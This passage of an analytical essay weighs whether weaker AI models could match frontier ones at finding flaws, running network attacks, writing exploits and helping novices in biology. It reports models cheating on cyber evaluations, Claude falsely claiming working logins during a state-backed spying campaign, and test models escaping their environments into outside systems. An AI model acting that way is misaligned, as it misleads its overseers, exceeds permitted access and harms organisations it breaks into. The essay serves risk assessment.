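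Fort first tried the scanner on the complete file with the FreeBSD flaw, using six models and three runs each. The models found the flaw in 13 of 18 runs, and in 17 of 18 they correctly reported no such flaw in the corrected file. Three of these models had also been in the earlier test on corrected code, so their results can be compared with and without the scaffold. GPT-OSS-20b went from no correct verdicts on the corrected code to three out of three, but found the real flaw in two runs instead of three. Qwen3 32B did no better on the corrected code and found the real flaw only once. GPT-OSS-120b was right every time in both studies. The extra rounds of review seem to have removed false alarms but also caused some missed flaws, although three runs per model are too few to measure this tradeoff. The test on the corrected file also counted only reports of this particular flaw, so it would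 not have recorded a false alarm about something else.

He then scanned the FreeBSD kernel, the core of the operating system, which has about 35,000 files and 7.5 million lines of code. The scan took ten hours with GPT-5.4-nano, OpenAI's smallest and cheapest model at the time. Hundreds of suspected flaws remained after the model reviewed its own findings. Fort's team used stronger coding assistants to help examine the scanner's 30 to 40 most confident findings, and some were real. FreeBSD's maintainer for the relevant component confirmed one and prepared a fix, and the security team began investigating a memory flaw that had apparently been in the code for 26 years. The model fees for this scan, a similar one of OpenBSD and all the tests came to less than $100.

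This is the best evidence in AISLE's favour because nobody knew about these flaws beforehand, so nobody could have pointed the model at them. A small model with a simple scaffold searched a very large program and detected suspected flaws. But people and better models did the final verification, and they checked only a fraction of the suspected flaws. Nobody knows how many of the rest were real, or whether the famous FreeBSD flaw would have ranked high enough for anyone to read about it. Fort also says the scanner reliably detected only a handful of the 15 flaws AISLE had earlier found in the encryption library OpenSSL, and would probably miss many complex logical flaws. He reports new suspected flaws in OpenBSD but does not say that the scan found the 27-year-old one.

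Comparing $100 with $20,000 for Mythos overstates the saving, though there is one. The $100 excludes the time of AISLE's experts, and Anthropic got findings of a different kind for its $20,000, including the flaw that most of the small models had trouble with. Vidoc's method cost up to $30 a file, and at that price running it on the FreeBSD kernel would cost about a million dollars.

### Testing the whole job

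XBOW attacks its customers' websites, with their permission, to find weaknesses. *Mythos for Offensive Security* (Ziegler, 2026) describes the company's benchmark, which is built from real web applications frozen at versions with known flaws. A model working inside XBOW's system passes a case only if it proves within 80 actions that it can exploit the flaw, so false alarms and plausible but unproven reports get no credit.

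Mythos missed 42% fewer flaws than Opus 4.6, and 55% fewer when both could read the site's source code. If Opus missed 50 flaws out of 100, Mythos would miss 29, or about 22 with the source code. Its lead over GPT-5.5, which was already on public sale, was smaller. When Ziegler compared the models at equal estimated cost, Mythos was no longer the best, and he thought it was often more sensible to let GPT-5.5 run for longer. A somewhat weaker model could therefore be as good or better for someone with a fixed budget. But GPT-5.5 was one of the strongest models in the world, so this conclusion does not apply to a model that fits on a laptop.

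XBOW also found that Mythos had mixed judgement. The model rejected false positives better than many earlier models, but it sometimes rejected real flaws when the evidence did not formally meet its criteria, and it tended to overstate the practical importance of its findings. XBOW had tested the model early at Anthropic's invitation, and it had a commercial interest in the results. As Ziegler himself says, XBOW's finding that access to the live website mattered more than access to the source code is the case for buying its service.

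### curl and Firefox

Two well-known free programs produced opposite results. Firefox's came in April, and curl's, which sceptics widely quoted, came in May. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, Stenberg (2026) writes that he accepted an offer of access to Mythos but never got it, and that someone with access scanned curl's 178,000 lines for him. The report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours' work, curl's security team concluded that three were false positives, one was an ordinary bug and one was a real, low-severity vulnerability. The report also described about twenty ordinary bugs, with hardly any false positives.

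Over the previous eight to ten months, other AI tools, including AISLE's, had led to 200 to 300 fixes in curl, probably including a dozen or more for vulnerabilities. Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos was "primarily marketing" and that he saw no evidence it was significantly better at finding flaws than the earlier tools. He added that he could speak only for one codebase.

The earlier tools scanned curl when the easy flaws were still there to find, and Mythos scanned what was left, so the totals cannot rank the tools. They do count against the strong claim that Mythos would find a mass of serious flaws that weaker tools could not see. Curl's thorough testing can't fully explain why Mythos didn't find more, because there were still flaws to find in November. Stenberg reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that Anthropic's free scanning service sent curl another 45 supposed vulnerabilities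 that month, and the team accepted five, all of low severity. However, Stenberg does not know which model the service uses, and some of the code had changed since May.

The November figures also show how much a false-positive rate depends on what counts as a false positive. Of the 45 reports, 36 described real bugs that were not vulnerabilities, and four described no bug at all. The false-positive rate was therefore 9% if any real bug counts as a correct report, and 89% if only a vulnerability does. Curl had recently raised its bar for what counts as a vulnerability, so some reports that would previously have counted as vulnerabilities were classed as ordinary bugs.

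Mozilla fixed 22 security flaws in version 148 of its Firefox browser after scanning it with Opus 4.6, and 271 in version 150 after scanning with Mythos, according to the announcement quoted in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (Schneier, 2026). Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. In April it fixed 423 security flaws from all sources, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025.

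Mozilla changed its method between the scans that produced the counts of 22 and 271, so the two numbers, which Anthropic's update sets side by side, don't compare the models alone. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* explains that the company built its own scaffold after fixing the first flaws Anthropic had sent. The scaffold let a model write and run tests to check suspected flaws, with many copies working in parallel on different files. Mozilla credits both the better models and the better scaffold. It had already found what it calls an impressive number of unknown flaws by running Opus 4.6 in the scaffold, and it says that switching to Mythos then improved every part of the process. It gives no counts for the two models on the same code with the same effort, so nobody can say how much of the increase came from the better model and how much from the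 scaffold.

Mozilla does not sell a scanner, but it was working with Anthropic and had early access to the model. It also had resources that few free software projects can match. More than 100 people contributed code, and engineers reviewed the reports as they came in. Years earlier, Mozilla had tried GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 without such a system and given up on scaling the work because of too many false positives.

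Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) raises the same difficulty for the wider increase in reported flaws. Across 21 notable organisations, serious vulnerabilities were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had also committed up to $100 million in usage credits to the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that much funding. Epoch AI thought Mythos's advantage at this stage was probably that it produced fewer false positives and better judged which flaws mattered. The XBOW results fit the claim about false positives, but the claim about judgement is less secure because maintainers often lowered Claude's ratings later.

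A proper comparison would give both models the same code, scaffold and budget. Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* (2026) met the first condition in August by testing models on the same code. The test used 144 real examples of a common web flaw, in which a site fails to check whether a user is allowed to see the record they request. Mythos found 20 of them, which placed it 15th of 17 configurations. Its reports were correct 80% of the time, the fifth-best rate. The open-weight model GLM 5.2 found about 23 with slightly fewer false alarms.

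Semgrep could run Mythos only inside an Anthropic product designed to look for many kinds of flaw, and it graded Mythos's answers differently from the other models' answers. The scaffold alone can affect results more than the choice of model does. GPT-5.6 Sol found 6.5 times as many flaws in the best of three scaffolds as in the worst, and in one of them it did worse than Mythos. The result is therefore weak evidence that GLM 5.2 is the better model, but it suggests that a buyer looking for this kind of flaw could do as well with GLM 5.2 as with Mythos in the form then available.

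### How far the argument holds

The argument is often right about detecting flaws. Once somebody has narrowed the search, small open-weight models can recognise some serious flaws of a familiar kind, and larger public models can recognise subtler ones. Expert teams can also automate much of the narrowing. AISLE found new flaws in a major operating system that way, and Mozilla did the same in its browser with Opus 4.6. It would be false to claim that only Mythos could find old flaws in well-tested software.

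This matters for misuse too, because a skilled criminal group can build a scaffold as well as a security company can. The group might not need to build one, since AISLE has published its scanner. But someone would still have to pick the real flaws out of the hundreds that survive the scanner's review, and every successful replication so far has come from people who do that for a living. None of these tests measured how long a beginner with a small model takes to find a usable flaw.

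Much of the public debate left these conditions out. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* opened by saying that small, openly available models could reproduce most of the analyses Anthropic had displayed, based on the AISLE and Vidoc studies. AISLE had replicated two of the displayed flaws, giving its models code that had already been isolated as relevant, and most of them failed on one of the two. Vidoc had used two large closed models. The article later reported the false alarms on corrected code, but a reader who stopped at the headline would have thought that small models had found the flaws on their own.

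*Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay by a former penetration tester on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes how commentators such as Gary Marcus and Cal Newport cited AISLE's study, and argues that public discussion often went well beyond what the study claimed. It also notes that Schneier, who relied on the study when he called Mythos marketing hype, advises AISLE. But the essay overstates the models' weakness when it says that those in Semgrep's first test mostly failed even when given the right function. That is roughly true of complete explanations of the OpenBSD flaw but wrong about FreeBSD, where the closed models recognised the problem every time.

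## Reliability in carrying a cyberattack through to the end

Finding a flaw is only part of a cyberattack. Someone who wants to steal a company's research has to get into its network, work out what is there, move from machine to machine, gain wider access and copy the research out. A failure at any step can end the attempt. A weaker model may therefore succeed at each step most of the time and still rarely complete the attack.

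### From single steps to a whole attack

Because the chances of success at each step multiply, a small difference per step can become a large one over a whole attack. The table assumes 20 necessary steps, each with the same chance of success regardless of what happened before.

| Chance per step | Chance of completing all 20 steps | Chance of at least one completed attack in 20 tries |
|---|---|---|
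| 80% | 1% | 21% |
| 90% | 12% | 93% |
| 95% | 36% | over 99.9% |
| 99% | 82% | over 99.9% |

A model that scores 99 on a test of 100 separate steps would complete a 20-step attack almost seven times as often as one that scores 90, though most people would call the two scores close. The better model would complete a 40-step attack 67% of the time, and the weaker one 1.5% of the time.

AISI allows for this by measuring how long a task models can complete reliably, based on the time a human expert would need. In February 2026 it estimated that the length of task frontier models could complete 80% of the time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Three months earlier, it had estimated a doubling time of eight months. An 80% success rate is hard to maintain on longer tasks. A model that completes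 one-hour tasks 80% of the time and makes mistakes at a steady rate will complete five-hour tasks only 33% of the time.

Real attacks usually leave more room for error than those in the table. There may be several routes to the same files, and a model that notices a failed step can often repeat it. Noticing mistakes can help as much as making far fewer of them. For example, if a model with a 90% chance of success at each step always notices its failures and gets one more try at each, its chance per step rises to 99%, and its chance of completing the attack rises from 12% to 82%.

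### When trying again makes up the difference

An attacker can also repeat the whole attack. If each try has a 12% chance of success, 20 independent tries have about a 93% chance of producing at least one success (last column of the table). On average, a model with a 90% chance per step needs about eight tries for each success, and a model with a 99% chance needs 1.2. The less reliable model still costs less per success if each of its tries costs less than about a seventh as much, and small models are often far cheaper than that.

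This is a serious reply on behalf of the sufficiency premise, but it depends on four conditions.

The attacker has to be able to tell a success from a failure. If a model reports success on all 20 tries and only two or three are real, somebody has to find out which. Even an automatic check can mislead, because a model that cheats may pass it without doing the job it was meant to measure. AISI found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations.

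Each attempt must also use up little of the attacker's money and other resources. The fee for running the model may be the smallest part. A stolen password works only until its owner changes it, and an attacker who wastes it on a failed attempt may not have another.

Failures have to go unnoticed as well. Suppose each failed try has a 20% chance of alerting a defender, who then shuts the attacker out for good. Even with unlimited tries, the model with the 12% success rate would succeed only 41% of the time, while the model with the 82% rate would succeed 96% of the time.

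Finally, the model must not keep making the same mistake. A model that succeeds 12% of the time on a test that tries each network once might have a 12% chance against every network, or it might always beat 12% of networks and never beat the rest. With twenty tries against one randomly chosen network, the first kind of model would have about a 92% chance of succeeding at least once, while the second would still have a 12% chance.

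Building an attack on a known flaw often meets the first three conditions, because the attacker can test it unobserved on his own copy of the software and see whether it works. An attack on a live network meets fewer of them, but an attacker who does not care which company he robs can treat each one as a new attempt. At a 12% success rate, he would get into about 120 of 1,000 similar companies, and a defender who kept him out of one would not protect the others. Reliability matters most to an attacker who wants a particular, well-guarded target.

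### The first completed network attack, April 2026

AISI tests models on cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that a model has to attack without human help. One of them, The Last Ones, represents a small, weakly defended company. The attack has 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates it would take a person 20 hours.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the attack, in 3 of 10 tries. Mythos completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps, almost three-quarters as many, but never finished the attack.

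Ten runs per model are too few to be sure of the second comparison. If the two models were equally reliable and 3 of the 20 runs succeeded, all three successes would be Mythos's about 11% of the time. The higher average number of steps makes a real difference more likely, but we can't tell how large it was from this result alone. AISI also stopped each run at 100 million tokens, while Mythos was still improving with larger budgets, so a failure meant only that the model had not finished within that limit.

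OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was on sale to the public, finished the same range a few weeks later in 2 of 10 tries, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). AISI then tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished the range in 6 of 10 tries, compared with 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5 in that round, according to Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. The new version was also the first model to finish a second range, which simulates an industrial control system, and did so in 3 of 10 tries.

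The Last Ones suits a less reliable model that can try again, because it has no defenders and AISI did not penalise models for actions that would set off alarms. If the true chance of success per try is 30% for GPT-5.5 and 60% for the newer Mythos, five independent tries would give GPT-5.5 an 83% chance of at least one success and Mythos 99%. An attacker with a weakly defended target could therefore have done nearly as well with GPT-5.5, which is public. The same conclusion can't be drawn for Opus 4.6, because its ten failures don't show whether another hundred tries would have produced a success.

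### The hardened network, December 2026

AISI had planted a weak route into The Last Ones for models to find. For Zero Energy, its hardest range so far, it planted none. The range simulates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research, and AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it. The security company SpecterOps helped, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, the institute reported on three OpenAI models. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the counts, times and costs:

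| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |

A twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra ended early because of an unrelated technical fault. The fastest run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, a figure many headlines used. A typical run took about three times as long and cost more than three times as much.

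The argument that a weaker model would suffice holds for GPT-6 Astra, which did the same job every time. It took nearly three times as long and cost two and a half times as much, but an extra $261 would deter few people who wanted a company's research. On this evidence, the argument fails for GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released only in July, because Sol never succeeded and retrying doesn't help a model that has no chance of success.

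Sol may have had a small chance of success rather than none. *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (Thesis9, 2026) reports AISI's caveat that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions. GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes in 12 runs also don't prove that it never fails, since a model with a 78% success rate would succeed in all 12 runs about 5% of the time.

The way the two Astra models succeeded also makes it less convincing that Sol could succeed simply by trying again. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that AISI gave the models only an objective. They formed hypotheses, designed experiments and built or repaired their own tools, behaviour that AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges. If the attack needs a discovery that Sol cannot make, Sol will fail at the same place each time. OpenAI says its highest cyber risk rating,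 "Critical", covers a model that can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from a high-level goal alone. AISI thought its results supported OpenAI's decision to give both Astra models that rating.

Several conditions made the test easier than a real attack. AISI tested the models without the safeguards that OpenAI applies in public use. The range had automated protection but no security team to look for the intruder during the 15 or 43 hours a typical run took. A mistake in the set-up also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended. The models had no login details, but Thesis9 reports that AISI regarded them as effectively starting with a foothold inside the network. Zorz adds that one built-in Windows protection was off because it did not work well in the simulation, and that the software lacked the latest security updates.

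Other conditions may have made the attack harder. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud services, real users or neglected old systems, which left less to search but also fewer ways in. The models had no internet access. AISI described the result as a floor on what the models can do. AISI did not measure how much they would help a human attacker, which an estimate of uplift would need.

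Sol was tested on the same range, so the mistake in the set-up and the missing security team do not explain the difference between the models. They do limit what the results show about real networks. With defenders present, the ranking might stay the same while every model's success rate fell. The difference in speed between the two Astra models might also matter much more, because the slower one would give a security team an extra day to notice the attack.

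OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to get prohibited cyber help in the company's tests, up from 59% for Sol, according to SecurityWeek. A criminal using the public versions might therefore get more out of Sol than out of a stronger model that refuses to help him, but that would not show that Sol could carry an attack through to the end.

### Single tasks and whole scenarios

The security company Irregular tested the same pair, Sol and GPT-6 Astra, on tasks of different lengths. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 20 of 22 self-contained tasks at least once. On CyScenarioBench, which requires a model to plan an operation, carry it out and recover from failures, Astra succeeded 59% of the time on average and Sol 27%. Astra's two results cannot be compared directly, because the first counts a task as solved if any of several tries succeeded and the second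 is an average, but Astra often failed at the longer operations even though it could solve nearly every self-contained task.

Three independent tries by Sol at 27% would give it a 61% chance of at least one success, slightly better than one try by Astra. In these scenarios the weaker model could match the stronger one with a few tries, provided its failures were independent and had no consequences. The difference was just as clear on Irregular's tests against real software and hardware. Astra's success rate was 63% on the easy challenges, 30% on the medium ones and 39% on the hard ones, while Sol's was between 14% and 17% on all three. Neither model solved any challenges in the hardest category, so Astra had no measured advantage on those targets.

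### Turning a known flaw into a working attack

Carlini and colleagues compared models at writing exploits, the code or input that takes advantage of a flaw. They asked Claude Opus 4.6 to build working exploits for flaws that it had found in Firefox and Mozilla had since fixed. It succeeded twice in several hundred tries. When they repeated the experiment with Mythos, it succeeded 181 times.

Opus could therefore "do the task" as the sufficiency premise uses the phrase. If it made 300 tries, its two successes would average one per 150 tries. An attacker working on his own computer might accept that rate. But both successes may have come from an unusually easy flaw, in which case thousands more tries on a harder one might produce nothing.

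Carlini and colleagues also say that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos to find a serious flaw overnight and had a complete, working exploit the next morning. This is a sign of skill substitution, in which the model supplies knowledge that the user lacks. But software engineers at an AI company are not typical beginners, and Carlini and colleagues do not say how often such requests failed.

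Outside researchers soon made the comparison with other companies' models. *ExploitBench* (2026), a test from Carnegie Mellon University, uses 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code on web pages. A model receives a description of each flaw and must exploit it with the browser's normal protections on. It can earn up to 16 points per flaw, with the fewest for reaching and triggering it and the most for running arbitrary code. A program grades each attempt, so a plausible explanation alone earns no points.

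By 18 May, Mythos had average scores of 9.90 and 9.55 in two set-ups. It reached the highest level on 16 to 18 of the 41 flaws, while GPT-5.5 reached it on one or two. The Decoder reports that Seunghyun Lee, one of the test's creators, read the records of Mythos's work and compared the model to a "fairly competent" browser security researcher. In one case, Mythos developed a technique that Lee and a colleague had dismissed as too complex.

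GPT-5.5 was about twelve times cheaper to run, at roughly $25 a try. The Decoder suggests that OpenAI might close the gap with Mythos by spending more on computing. If GPT-5.5 had an independent 2-in-41 chance of exploiting any given flaw on each try, twelve tries would give it a 45% chance of success, about the same as Mythos has on one try. But if it could exploit the same two flaws every time and never the other 39, it would still exploit only two after twelve tries. The published totals fit both possibilities, and the difference matters a great deal to an attacker targeting one particular flaw, because retrying would help only in the first case.

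The gap had almost closed by the time of GPT-5.6 Sol. In the table that OpenAI published with the model, Sol scored 73.5% on ExploitBench, which tests writing exploits for known browser flaws, while Mythos Preview scored 74.2% and the newer Mythos 5 scored 78%, as Penligent's *GPT-5.6 vs Claude Mythos for Cybersecurity* reports. These figures are not comparable with those from May, when Mythos Preview's better average was 62% of the available points. GPT-6 Astra later got a perfect score in testing that OpenAI described. Despite its ExploitBench score, Sol still could not finish Zero Energy, where it had to find its own way in.

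### Why the tests disagree

In May there was good evidence both that Mythos was far ahead of GPT-5.5 and that the two were about equal. On AISI's hardest capture-the-flag tasks, in which a model must break into a small prepared system and retrieve a hidden piece of text, GPT-5.5 succeeded 71.4% of the time and Mythos 68.6%, as Digital Today reports. On the 32-step range they were only one success apart. The Decoder notes that Mythos did somewhat better than GPT-5.5 in AISI's tests but at a much higher cost. From these results alone, one could reasonably conclude that GPT-5.5, which was already on sale, would do as well as Mythos, which was restricted.

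One reason for the disagreement is that the tests measure different skills. A capture-the-flag task is usually short and self-contained. A network attack requires a model to carry out a long plan, often with known techniques, while ExploitBench requires expert work on one very difficult piece of software. Epoch AI, a research group, combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which test exploiting flaws rather than finding them, into a single index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend (90% range 3 to 13) and GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5). These ranges overlap, so the size of Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5 is uncertain even on a measure that favours Mythos Preview.

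Many of the older tests had also become too easy. A test cannot show how far apart two models are when both score near the maximum. Epoch AI's example is CyberGym, a collection of 1,507 known flaws on which a model only has to make the program crash in the right way. Anthropic said that when it released Mythos, no public exploit benchmark was hard enough to measure the model. The company then worked with the researchers who produced two new benchmarks, ExploitBench and ExploitGym. The complaint was fair, although Anthropic had an obvious interest in tests that would show its model's lead. Differences near the top of a scale also matter most in a long attack, since raising the success rate per step from 95% to 99% more than doubles the chance of completing 20 steps.

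Even the two new tests gave different estimates of the gap. Of the 898 real flaws in *ExploitGym*, Mythos exploited 157 and GPT-5.5 exploited 120, a lead of about 30%, compared with at least eight to one at the highest level of ExploitBench. As Epoch AI explains, the main ExploitGym test switches standard protections off, while ExploitBench leaves them on. ExploitGym also covers a wider range of software and includes flaws that may not allow a full attack. The most likely explanation is that GPT-5.5 could do much of the ordinary work but had trouble getting past the protections. A real target would normally have those protections on, so ExploitBench is the better guide to attacks on an up-to-date browser, though ExploitGym may be more informative about older or badly maintained software.

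Some people were comparing different versions of Mythos Preview. Epoch AI points out that Anthropic had an early version and a much stronger one that it gave to its partners in April. The early version was very close to GPT-5.5, and some of the published scores came from it. Sceptics who cited those scores described the early version correctly, but their conclusion did not hold for the stronger version, whose release was in dispute.

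### What attackers have done with AI

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude in a spying campaign against about thirty organisations and had broken into a few of them. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) calls it the first large-scale campaign conducted almost entirely by AI. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90% of the work. People chose the targets and made perhaps four to six important decisions in each operation. Claude made mistakes that a test of single steps could easily miss. It sometimes claimed to have login details that did not work, or presented public information as a secret discovery. The attackers therefore had to check its results, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

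A few human checks can make an unreliable model much more useful. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of completing each step of a 20-step attack, and a person checks its work after every fourth step. The model will complete four steps in a row 66% of the time. When it fails, the person can have it repeat those four steps instead of the whole attack, so each group of four takes about one and a half tries on average. The attack would succeed 12% of the time without checks, but with them it is likely to succeed, as long as the failures are harmless and the person can recognise them. A skilled group can therefore use a weaker model than a beginner would need. The Claude models of autumn 2025 would count as weaker models today, and with expert help they were good enough to get into several real organisations.

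Frontier models have also broken into real systems by accident. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached systems outside the test during security tests in the summer of 2026. In most cases they used basic means, such as exposed login details. Booz Allen describes one exception, in which a model found new flaws, escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face's network. Booz Allen sells cyber services and uses the case to argue for more spending on them. Still, both kinds of incident fit the results from the ranges. Using an exposed password takes little ability, so a weaker model could probably have done the same, but only very capable models can be expected to devise their own way in.

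As late as September, nobody had observed a rise in attacks comparable to the record number of security fixes software makers were issuing. By 24 November the NCSC was reporting "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers were using ready-made scaffolds, designed for companies to test their own defences, with either cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. None of the weaknesses they exploited was new, and the NCSC said good basic security would have prevented nearly all the attacks.

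This is the strongest real-world evidence for the argument. Cheap open models already seem to be enough for attacks on badly protected organisations, and a better model might add little. The evidence is less clear about the attackers who bought resold access, because the NCSC did not say which closed models they used. Some may have paid for a frontier model because the open ones kept failing.

The NCSC's account also helps explain how an unreliable model can eventually succeed through repeated attempts. The NCSC says the scaffolds search exhaustively, learn immediately from failures and run cheaply at scale. This persistence also makes the attacks noisy and easy to detect, although the NCSC warns that future scaffolds may be quieter. A security team can use the noise to stop an attack before a later attempt succeeds, but if nobody is watching, the attacker can keep trying.

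## Skill, and the trials of AI help in biology

In the tests on simulated networks, the model carried out the attack by itself. In biology, the outcome also depends on the person using the model, because a language model cannot handle laboratory equipment unless somebody builds it a robotic laboratory. Testing the argument that a weaker model would suffice therefore means comparing what the same kind of person achieves with each model.

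The main concern is skill substitution, in which a model supplies knowledge or judgement that the user lacks. A history graduate who asks a model why an experiment failed may get an answer he could not have worked out alone, whereas a virologist who asks it to summarise fifty papers may save a fortnight of reading she could have done herself. In the earlier example with made-up figures, novices like the graduate accounted for 19 of the 20 extra crimes.

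### Three questions about a model's help

Suppose a woman who has never tiled a bathroom decides to tile her own. She can learn the steps from a library book, but a friend who has done the job before can look at her first row and tell her that the adhesive is too dry. Whether the tiles stay up also depends on her own manual skill and on whether she asks the friend in time.

A model's help in biology can be judged by whether it states the facts, whether it corrects the user's mistakes, and whether a novice who has it succeeds at practical work. People who answer a claim of biological risk by saying that the information is already available address only the first of these. A textbook cannot examine a failed experiment, and a small model that can reproduce the textbook's facts may still misdiagnose the failure.

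The best-known test of the second ability is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which the nonprofit SecureBio built with the Center for AI Safety. It asks about laboratory methods and what went wrong in experiments, and leaves out openly hazardous material. A correct answer must pick out every true statement from a list, which is why virologists average only about 22%. In early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of them on questions from their own specialties, according to a post for the AI evaluation group METR (2026). Epoch AI reviewed developers' published biological risk evaluations and found that automatically graded question sets like this one made up about 40% of Anthropic's, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's.

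A high score doesn't guarantee that a model will correct a beginner. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, point out that experts write the test questions in technical language. A novice has to notice that something is wrong, describe it well enough to get a useful answer, and recognise a bad answer.

Sometimes the model also has to object without being asked, and even frontier models do this poorly. More than a dozen specialists probed Claude Mythos Preview for Anthropic and found that it tended to elaborate on flawed assumptions instead of challenging them. Anthropic reports that outside testers saw a related problem in the later Mythos 5, which often detected the flaws in a request but went ahead anyway.

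It is also unclear who benefits most. Several of the specialists who tested Mythos Preview thought it helped most where the user knew least, though one warned that people may simply miss errors outside their own field. Anthropic's chemistry testers, however, found that users with more expertise got more out of Mythos 5, although non-experts still did significantly better with the model than with the internet alone.

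### The debate over tacit knowledge

Tacit knowledge is know-how that people gain by doing and find hard to put into words. Olvera argues in *Tacit Knowledge* that laboratory skills come from hands-on mentoring, and that delicate procedures depend on muscle memory and sense memory that nobody acquires by reading. If so, a model trained on everything written about a procedure still lacks much of what a beginner needs. People who make this argument also point out that governments have spent heavily on biological weapons and seldom got what they expected, because living organisms behave unpredictably and people with the right experience were scarce.

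Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, reply that the term lumps together skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it. Learning to follow a procedure in the right order and recognise common failures takes weeks to months by their estimate, while diagnosing an undocumented failure takes years of experience. They argue that the simplest route to misuse requires only the foundational skills. As evidence that ordinary people can learn these, they cite the 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedical science that US institutions awarded in 2022 and the 7,500 students who enter the iGEM engineering competition each year.

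Those figures show that the basic skills are common. They are weaker evidence about a person working alone, since most graduates and competitors had teachers, equipment and colleagues who could see what they were doing wrong. Jia and colleagues also mention amateurs who taught themselves at home. Those amateurs are closer to the case that matters, but their successes reveal little about how many others gave up.

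Brent and McKelvey (2025) conclude in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that existing models can guide motivated users through developing a weapon. Revill and Jefferson take a middle position, arguing that information and communications technology has partly eroded some aspects of tacit knowledge. For instance, a video can show a hand movement that a paragraph could not describe.

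Automation could further reduce the need for skill. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University in which AI agents turn a written request into an experiment and run the instruments. Turner thinks such laboratories can reduce the expertise their users need. But people built and stocked this one and fixed some of its equipment failures, and the published work does not show that a novice could use it for anything dangerous.

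If no amount of text can replace practice, a frontier model adds little risk, but only because neither it nor a weaker model is enough. It is therefore contradictory to claim both that a free model can already do the job and that no model can teach it, unless the two claims refer to different parts of the job. If Jia and colleagues are right that beginners can pick up the manual skills without AI, the remaining difficulty is in planning and diagnosis. Better models can help more with these, so the difference between a weaker model and a frontier one would matter more.

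### The first trials, 2024

The RAND and OpenAI trials mentioned earlier, both published in January 2024, found that people with a language model did not do significantly better than people with only the internet. Participants in both trials produced written plans or answers.

RAND had 36 people, from novices to experts, work in teams on plans for an attack. Some teams had one of two language models as well as the internet. Plans written with one model scored slightly higher than plans written with the internet alone, and plans written with the other scored slightly lower. With so few teams, only a large effect would have been detectable, and the models' refusals hindered some participants.

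OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students, and gave half of each group GPT-4. The biologists who received it used a research version that would not refuse requests. On a ten-point scale, the model raised the average accuracy of the biologists' answers by 0.88 points and that of the students' by 0.25. If that difference was real, the more skilled group gained more. One would expect the opposite if the model were mainly substituting for skill.

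These results could not show whether a weaker model would have done as well as GPT-4.

### Novices at a screen and at a laboratory bench

Two later trials used models from around mid-2025, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. One found that the models helped novices a great deal, and the other found little clear benefit.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices computer-based problems from eight test sets, including the VCT. Ten participants from non-scientific backgrounds alternated between having several models and having only the internet. The other 47 had technical backgrounds, and most did one long task under one condition. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four test sets that had expert scores.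 The experts could use the internet but had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had ample time, so the comparison may favor the novices.

On paper, then, the models did substitute for skill. The novices may even have held the models back, because the models often scored higher alone. Safeguards didn't get in the way much, as 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting the sensitive information they needed.

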